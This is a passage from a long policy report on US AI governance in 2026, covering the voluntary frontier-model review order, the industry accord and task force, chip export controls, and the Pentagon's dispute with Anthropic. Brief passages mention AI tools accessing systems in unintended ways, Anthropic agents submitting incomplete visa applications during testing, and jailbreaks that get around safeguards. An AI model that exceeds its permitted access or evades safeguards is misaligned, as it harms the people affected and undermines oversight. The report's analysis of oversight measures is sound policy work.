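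Wiles reportedly played down the FDA comparison inside the administration. It also fit the draft order poorly. As Görgen points out, Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft offered a voluntary arrangement under the president's authority, with classified tests, and included the clause against mandatory licensing. Görgen calls the draft the compromise between the factions, and that seems right, since the officials who wanted scrutiny had given up on making it mandatory before the disagreement reached the president.

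They then lost the compromise too, when the order was shelved for twelve days. Görgen cites Washington Post reporting that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks each spoke to Trump between the night of 20 May and the next morning. Wiles told others that Sacks had changed the president's mind in a last-minute call. She and Bessent had not expected the reversal and were unhappy about it.

Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". That is hard to reconcile with the text, which let any developer decline to take part. The most charitable reading is that he accepted Sacks's forecast and judged the order by what it might become. A company might also find it awkward to refuse a request from the government that buys its products and issues its export licences.

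Wiles and Bessent then went to the president themselves, and at their urging he signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Both sides got what they wanted by persuading Trump directly, and the hierarchy of committees seems to have decided very little.

### What changed in the text

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, and on strictness they differ in one number.

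| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government's early access to a covered frontier model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| When that period ends | When the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |

The dispute plausibly caused the cut from 90 days to 30. Officials made the cut in the twelve days after the president rejected the longer version, while its opponents still had his attention. Thirty days also looks like a compromise between the draft's 90 and the 14 that some in industry wanted, according to BGR. But no participant has described the negotiation on the record, and the Journal's sources say only that Wiles and Bessent pressed for the version the president signed.

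The scheme was already voluntary in the draft, so the calls of 20 and 21 May cannot have made it so. The restriction to cyber capabilities also predates the cancellation. An earlier round of the same dispute may well have produced the licensing clause, since Görgen describes a rewrite that added it and Sacks was complaining about compulsion at the time. Hassett's remark probably helped, by showing opponents what an ambitious official could read into the scheme.

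The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not when it plans to release it publicly. These partners are outside organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. A bank on that list waits while only the government has the model, and under the May draft it might have waited three months. For someone with Bessent's worries, the shorter period is partly an improvement because banks get the model sooner. He might have preferred a guaranteed interval between the partners' access and the public's, but neither version has one, so a developer could comply with the order by releasing the model publicly a day after giving it to partners.

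"Up to" also makes the number a maximum. A developer that hands over a model for only two days complies with the order. If officials find something alarming in that time, the order gives them no power to delay the release or require a repair.

The licensing clause is narrower than most descriptions of it. It provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An agency therefore can't claim that the order's section on frontier models gave it such a power, but the clause doesn't prevent it from using a power it already had under another law. Nor can the clause bind Congress or a later president. Later that June, the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models without needing to rely on the order.

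Görgen also points out that the order is voluntary for companies that build the models but directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Neither camp seems to have objected to this. Hacking was already a crime, and prosecuting it does not delay any company's product.

Critics outside the administration disagreed about what the compromise would do. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, who said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the military-industrial complex and considered its "voluntarism" a fiction. He argued that officials could use such an open-ended order to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content. Which of them is right depends on how officials and companies behave under the order,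 but the document that would help outsiders judge this is secret.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework almost exactly at the order's 60-day deadline but kept the text secret. The reviews were happening by October, and Curi's sources said that officials had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Those sources also said that the Commerce Department managed the reviews, which is surprising because the order only requires that Commerce be consulted. The framework may have given Commerce the daily work and left the threshold to the NSA, or the sources may have been describing CAISI's older agreements with developers. The Journal reported that the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency had taken part in some of the evaluations.

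Secrecy makes it impossible to settle the argument over 90 or 30 days by looking at results. Outsiders cannot learn how long companies actually give the government, whether any have declined, or whether a developer has ever changed a model because of what officials found. Sacks therefore cannot show that the reviews delayed a product, nor can his opponents show that they prevented an attack.

### The industry-funded regulator

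The officials who had pushed for the order, including Wiles and Bessent, met almost daily over the summer to consider further safeguards. They also held regular calls with OpenAI's Sam Altman and executives at Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack in July added to their worries. As the talks moved on to biological weapons, senior health officials joined some of the meetings.

In August a second potential order ran into trouble. Demis Hassabis, chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet, had been proposing an industry-funded body to set standards and prevent harm. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokers pay for it, and it can fine or expel them from the business.

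Such a body could pay AI testers salaries that government rarely offers and change its rules faster than an agency could. It might also have suited both camps because it offered real scrutiny without a new federal regulator. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk did not, and each told Trump so separately. They asked who would choose the body's members and feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

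The objection was reasonable, even though it came from rivals. The companies that understand frontier models best are the ones the body would regulate, and they could write standards that are cheap for themselves and expensive for a newcomer. A government supervisor with the power to reject the body's rules would reduce that danger, but it would bring back the federal oversight the opponents disliked. Trump did not agree to the plan.

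Some of the officials complained to executives that it was hard to build consensus while chief executives kept contacting the president directly. On 14 September Trump said that the only AI regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned a live taping of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Huang took the call on stage.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical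 systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The accord goes further than the June order in one respect. The order covers hacking ability and a period before release, while the accord covers how companies control their models at all times, which was the problem in the Hugging Face attack. But the accord does not let the government examine the models. The company hires the auditor, and the results go to its own board.

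Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office, thinks this is stronger than it looks. He and other officials told Curi that audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law. A company that has its controls audited and then misrepresents them to investors risks being sued. But securities law protects investors, and a runaway model may harm people with no connection to the company.

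*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that voluntary commitments can also acquire force by shaping, over time, what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent might look at what its competitors had promised to do. Sacks's fear that voluntary measures will become duties could come true this way without any action by a regulator.

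Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day, but it mostly concerns vocabulary. It requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and puts no duties on companies. It also told the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. If Congress adopted a wider or narrower definition than the present one, existing laws could cover different products.

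The signatories' meeting with the administration on 3 December produced dates besides those for auditors and internal controls. CNA reports that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies are also to announce by the end of December how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. A company that misses these dates faces no stated penalty.

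### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited risk management there and at the Federal Reserve as a model for AI. The White House released few details, but the Journal and Politico obtained the founding charter, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. The charter names three vice chairs: Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Vance and Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as external participants.

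The force includes opponents of the May order in the process, which may make a last-minute call less likely. Curi describes its task as reconciling divided cabinet factions. Kupor told her that everybody agreed with the president on the need to win, but that Washington is political and people have different views. He opposes fixed legislation because the technology would outgrow it. He suggested that one possible outcome was dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, which would give the departments much more to disagree about.

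Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, which, counted from that date, ends on 12 February 2027. The final report is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross took on the accord. Michael was to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). The force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. If that means the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs,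 he will help write the assessment on which the force relies.

The White House said the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Yet the charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, and Clayton took up that idea in public two days later. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

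Compulsory incident reporting may be easier for the camps to agree on than review was. It doesn't delay releases, so developers don't lose time against China, and it fits Sacks's statement that companies are responsible for controlling their products. But it is a poor substitute for Bessent's purposes, because early access was supposed to let the banks prepare for an attack, and officials would receive a report only after one had begun.

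The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, says the task force's duties include organising the department's enforcement work on AI, dealing with Clayton's group, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Congress had less of a role. Several influential Republican senators heard nothing about the Super Intelligence Force before Trump announced it, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that it was no replacement for legislation.

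### New officials and a new Congress

Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. By the end of the month, two of the three officials who had argued for more review were out of their posts. On 6 November Trump replaced Wiles as chief of staff with Stephen Miller, an adviser best known for his hard line on immigration (Boston 25 News, *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*, 2026). Cairncross lost his job later that month, and Kirsten Davies, who had been the Pentagon's chief information officer, succeeded him.

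These changes were not simply a victory for Sacks. Wiles left after an election defeat. A person familiar with Cairncross's removal told the Journal that he lacked the credentials for the job, and Davies has run cybersecurity for large companies. The Journal also reports that Cairncross had clashed with colleagues and industry officials about AI oversight, but does not say that this was why he was removed. Sacks's side also lost Huang, who no longer runs Nvidia, and a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy has embarrassed the administration that took Huang's advice.

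Miller's way of working may matter more than his views on AI, about which little is known. He has told associates that he will not limit access to the president or filter the ideas people bring him, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Stephen Miller’s frenetic first week as White House chief of staff*. Wiles could not stop the calls in May even though she wanted the order. Under Miller, an adviser or executive who dislikes an agreed text should find it at least as easy to reopen. Ethics lawyers at first kept Miller out of AI discussions because his wife worked for SpaceX. She has since left the company and sold her shares, and a White House official said he may now take part in everything, according to Hindustan Times' *Stephen Miller cleared to join all White House policy discussions*.

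Sacks now expects the pressure to come from Congress. On his podcast on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it to censor opinions (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). His claim about censorship is speculation, but federal approval has some support in both parties. Before the election, the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bipartisan bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in the federal courts. Sacks's fear in May may therefore prove partly justified, although the Hugging Face attack and an election probably contributed more to this than 30 days of voluntary access did.

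Trump could veto such a bill. The new Congress convenes in January, about a month before Clayton's report is due.

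## Exports of AI chips and model weights: Commerce, State, the Pentagon and the White House

The Commerce Department lost influence to the security agencies over who tests frontier models, but it holds the legal power over exports. For much of 2026, the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative together could not get it to act against one company in Singapore.

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. State, Defense and Energy may review any application. The dispute over AI chips is mainly about how much American computing power China should be able to buy or rent, but Commerce's control of rule-writing and licensing has repeatedly affected the outcome.

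### One disputed licence

Suppose an American company applies to sell 20,000 AI chips to a Chinese cloud provider. Commerce, State and Energy would approve the sale, but the Pentagon believes the buyer works for the Chinese army. The deadlines below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, as in force in March 2026. The committees and their voting rules come from *Administration of Export Controls*, an order by Clinton (1995).

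| Latest day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | BIS | It refers the application to the other departments |
| 39 | The reviewing departments | The Pentagon recommends denial and cites a legal basis; a department that sends nothing counts as having no objection |
| 53 | Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant, hears the departments and decides alone, here for approval |
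| 58 | The Pentagon | An official confirmed by the Senate appeals in writing |
| 69 | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries vote, and the majority approves the sale |
| 74 | The Pentagon | The secretary of defense signs the next appeal himself |
| 85 | Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair, and the majority approves again |
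| 90 | The Pentagon | The secretary appeals to the president |

In this example, the Pentagon loses three times and still takes the question to the president. It cannot block the sale itself, which a right of concurrence would let it do, but being able to take the dispute that far gives it much more influence than a right to be heard would.

Departments rarely go that far. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, estimates that about 1% of applications reach it and that departments appeal 5 to 10% of its decisions. If there is a tie at the next level, the chair's decision stands. Kim describes the chair as something like a neutral judge and denies that Commerce routinely ignores the Pentagon. She was defending her own work against a proposal in Congress to let a single agency's view prevail, but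 her figures suggest that most licences cause no dispute.

The Treasury, the Trade Representative and the NSC have no vote on any of these committees, although the committees may invite other departments to take part. Intelligence officials attend without voting.

The deadlines are also less strict than they look. Time spent checking the buyer or waiting for the applicant to answer questions doesn't count, for example. In fiscal 2023 BIS took 38 days on average and refused 2% of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than three decades. Clinton's order gives exporters no right to sue over a missed deadline, and other departments can't appeal until Commerce makes a decision.

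These steps settle individual applications, but the standard officials apply affects many at once. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" they start with no fixed answer. Disputes over AI chips have mostly been about which standard should apply to which chips and countries.

### From chip limits to country tiers

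The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and were meant to slow China's military modernisation. BIS tightened them a year later. The 2022 test depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow the connection and keep selling. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new test used computing performance relative to the chip's size, and BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to stop resale.

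Chinese companies could still rent access to advanced American chips abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips because data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

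A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while arms-embargoed countries such as China stayed largely shut out. For most other countries, the framework capped imports of computing power, but companies could exceed the cap by accepting security and human rights standards, according to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025).

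The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Limits on chips achieve less if a rival can obtain the finished model. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computational operations in training. Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence, with a presumption of denial. The control covered some models that foreigners had trained on American chips, but not weights that a developer had already published. This threshold is easier to apply than the NSA's classified one because a company can count its own training operations, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

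The visible opposition to the rule came from industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the unusually long comment period of 120 days would let the Trump administration consult companies and other governments and make changes. The positions inside the Biden administration are much less clear. Commerce issued the rule and Raimondo presented it, but that does not show which department asked for the tiers or whether another wanted something stricter.

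On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until its formal repeal, and that BIS announced no replacement.

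The repeal took another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective on 19 November 2026 removed the diffusion framework, including its control on weights. The new rule does not replace that control, although the administration had restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models by a separate order in June.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia built the H20 chip for China, with performance low enough to escape the 2023 export limits. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. On 14 July Nvidia said that the government had promised licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales would be allowed. Two weeks later BIS had still not issued any licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

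The delay seems to result from disorder more than from a policy of refusal. Malay Mail reports that BIS had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and that its officials struggled to get Kessler's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. BIS had also not issued the new rules it was expected to, so people who wanted tougher controls were as unhappy as the exporters. A BIS spokesperson said Kessler was restoring the bureau's integrity.

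Trump went further in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) estimates that the H200 is far more capable than the H20 and about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. In January BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to that level. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) says that exporters must have a third party in the United States test the chips and must certify that American buyers have enough supply. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen customers who use the chips remotely.

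The government takes 25% of the price as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The chips take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The route may also have reduced sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions a reported worry in Beijing that chips that had passed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

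Approvals came quickly this time, and three sources for The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed them up. A House committee released records covering December 2025 to May 2026, in which the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Li (2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

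By then Beijing was the tighter constraint, restricting H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. An estimated 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Together, the two figures imply a price of about $4,000 a chip, far less than an H200 costs. Nvidia may have recorded the sales of most of the waiting chips at another time, or the estimate may be too high.

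### What selling chips to China does

The case for denying China chips is that developers need them both to train models and to run them, so a country with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of its best system, including for military planning or hacking. China cannot easily make up the shortage, because the same controls restrict the machines for making advanced chips. On this view, selling H200s gives away an advantage that is hard to win back, and buyers' promises about civilian use mean little when the government can call on any company's computers. Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy.

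Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the opposite. In his view, Chinese developers who build on American chips write their software for those chips and have less reason to support a domestic supplier. A complete ban would give that supplier a guaranteed market and the revenue to pay for better chips. Selling products a generation or two old would keep China dependent on America and fund American research. Axios reports that Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. Kessler defended the H200 rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

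The two sides disagree mainly about how soon China could make comparable chips in large numbers. If China needs only a few years whatever America does, withholding chips gains little time and loses American chipmakers a market. But if China needs much longer, each shipment provides computing power that it could not soon replace with its own chips.

Beijing blocked H200 imports in 2026 to help its own chipmakers. This counts against Huang's argument, because a government that does so will not let itself become dependent on Nvidia. It is weaker evidence against denying China the chips, since Chinese companies kept trying to get American ones, directly or through rented data centres, which suggests that domestic chips were scarce or inferior. But denial also depends on enforcement, because a ban that smugglers can get round harms Nvidia's lawful business without keeping the chips out of China.

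Renting complicates both positions. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on American technology that Washington can cut off, which is the outcome Huang argues for. But the company can train a model there and take the weights home, so anyone concerned about China's access to computing power will object to renting almost as much as to selling.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspected it of diverting some to China. BIS began investigating in 2024 and later referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to Financial Express's *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by BIS, Malaysia and Nvidia found no violations.

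From autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials wanted Commerce to add the company to the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling to listed companies. An interagency committee normally votes on additions, but Commerce chairs it and publishes the result. Kessler heard repeated warnings at deputies' meetings and answered that it was "a decision for the secretary", according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*.

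Axios, citing six people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them, reports that Trump approved action on suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. In November, Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer went with Lutnick from the Situation Room to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned of a trade war with China, and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

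The sources seem to come mostly from Lutnick's opponents, and a Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted him. But Bessent then made part of the complaint on the record, telling CNBC on 13 November that four departments had favoured listing Megaspeed and that "Commerce has the pen". According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, Trump said that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid an escalation with China.

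It is less clear whether Lutnick defied the president. One official told Axios that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change the president's mind. If he succeeded, Commerce was following Trump's latest instruction while the other departments were relying on an older one. Trump's wishes were also less clear than Bessent suggested. In Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*, Bessent says Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chip above the A100, an older model, but Trump had publicly allowed the much stronger H200 eleven months earlier. The White House declared complete confidence in Lutnick the day before Bessent spoke.

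Lutnick is due to testify under oath to the Senate on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). He took part in the November meetings and could give senators his account of them.

### A Commerce rule that the Treasury wrote

On 16 November BIS released a 132-page rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule appeared in Kessler's name, but BIS's announcement said it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the NSC, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this distancing unprecedented and thought coordination between the departments might have broken down.

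The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Suppliers also need a licence to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-owned recipients there are exempt if they report monthly. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign.

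Bessent's side therefore got most of what it wanted on rented computing by writing the rule itself and having Commerce publish it. The policy dispute ended with a shift in jurisdiction, at least for this rule. Trump's position had not moved as far. On the day of the release he said selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

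### Changes of adviser and changes of rule

Several of these decisions came soon after someone entered or left the president's circle, but the evidence of a connection is uneven.

| Change in people | Change in policy | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: Trump succeeds Biden | May 2025: BIS stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Strong: the new officials made the decision and gave reasons |
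| May 2025: the White House moves to halve the NSC staff | The same decision | Timing only, and the cuts came later in the month |
| March 2026: David Sacks gives up his post as AI adviser | May 2026: Trump first approves action on diverted chips | Timing only: Sacks kept his access, and a classified memo about Megaspeed reached Trump that month |
| 12 November 2026: Huang resigns from Nvidia | 16 November 2026: BIS releases the rule on remote access | Partial: the scandal probably hastened a rule already in preparation |

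Huang resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China, which China denies. Nvidia later reinstated him, according to The Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee*. The 132-page rule came out four days after he left, so officials had almost certainly started writing it before then. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule long-awaited.

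The cuts to the NSC's staff did not necessarily weaken export controls. The H20 and H200 decisions followed the cuts, but so did the strict rule of November 2026, which the NSC directed. Rubio, who ran the NSC, had himself written a warning about Megaspeed. Trump's talks with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang explain the H200 decision at least as well as the staff cuts do.

### Compromises in the text

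The diffusion rule's tiers gave security officials a worldwide licensing requirement while sparing companies most of the burden in allied markets. This looks like a compromise, though the only evidence for that is the rule's text and the industry's protests. The H200 conditions are easier to link to specific objections. The cap and the supply certificates address the complaint that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American developers, and the testing and customer checks address some of the security concerns.

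The payments are different, because giving 25% to the American government does not limit what a Chinese military laboratory can do with an H200. They may have made the sales easier to defend at home, and they give the government a reason to approve more sales. The payments appear to be a bargain between the president and a company, and there is no sign that any department asked for them.

Case-by-case review lets both sides avoid deciding. Exporters get a chance at a licence, opponents keep the right to object, and the argument moves to the committees that Commerce chairs. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the November rule uses the same standard. The Treasury may have written the rule, but Commerce will decide on the licences, and the Treasury has no vote if the other departments disagree.

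## Departments acting alone: the measures against Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the government had no agreed rule on what limits a developer could place on military use of its models, or on when officials could stop a release. Two departments acted against Anthropic using powers that Congress had given them with other dangers in mind. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and in June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to the company's two newest models.

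### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

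That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Pentagon officials say Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. By February only the two original limits remained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles.

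The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic had offered at a December 2025 meeting to make exceptions to its limits if officials called for permission in real time. No commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone during an attack, which is a good reason to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

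On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the military could not do without it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from conducting "any commercial activity" with the company.

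### The designation

Hegseth cited section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress created this power because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement or other relevant officials in his own department, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He does not have to consult any other department. The law does not let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

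On 2 March, after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum that became the government's whole rationale. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government largely abandoned the claim. On 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract. Anthropic received its formal notice the same day.

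Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### Two courts

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran.

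In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond, and had misapplied the statute. She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

Differences between the laws explain part of this. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. In Judge Gregory Katsas's words, the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A developer that trains limits into its model could therefore count as a risk even if its intentions are good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's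 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reading would also cover a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

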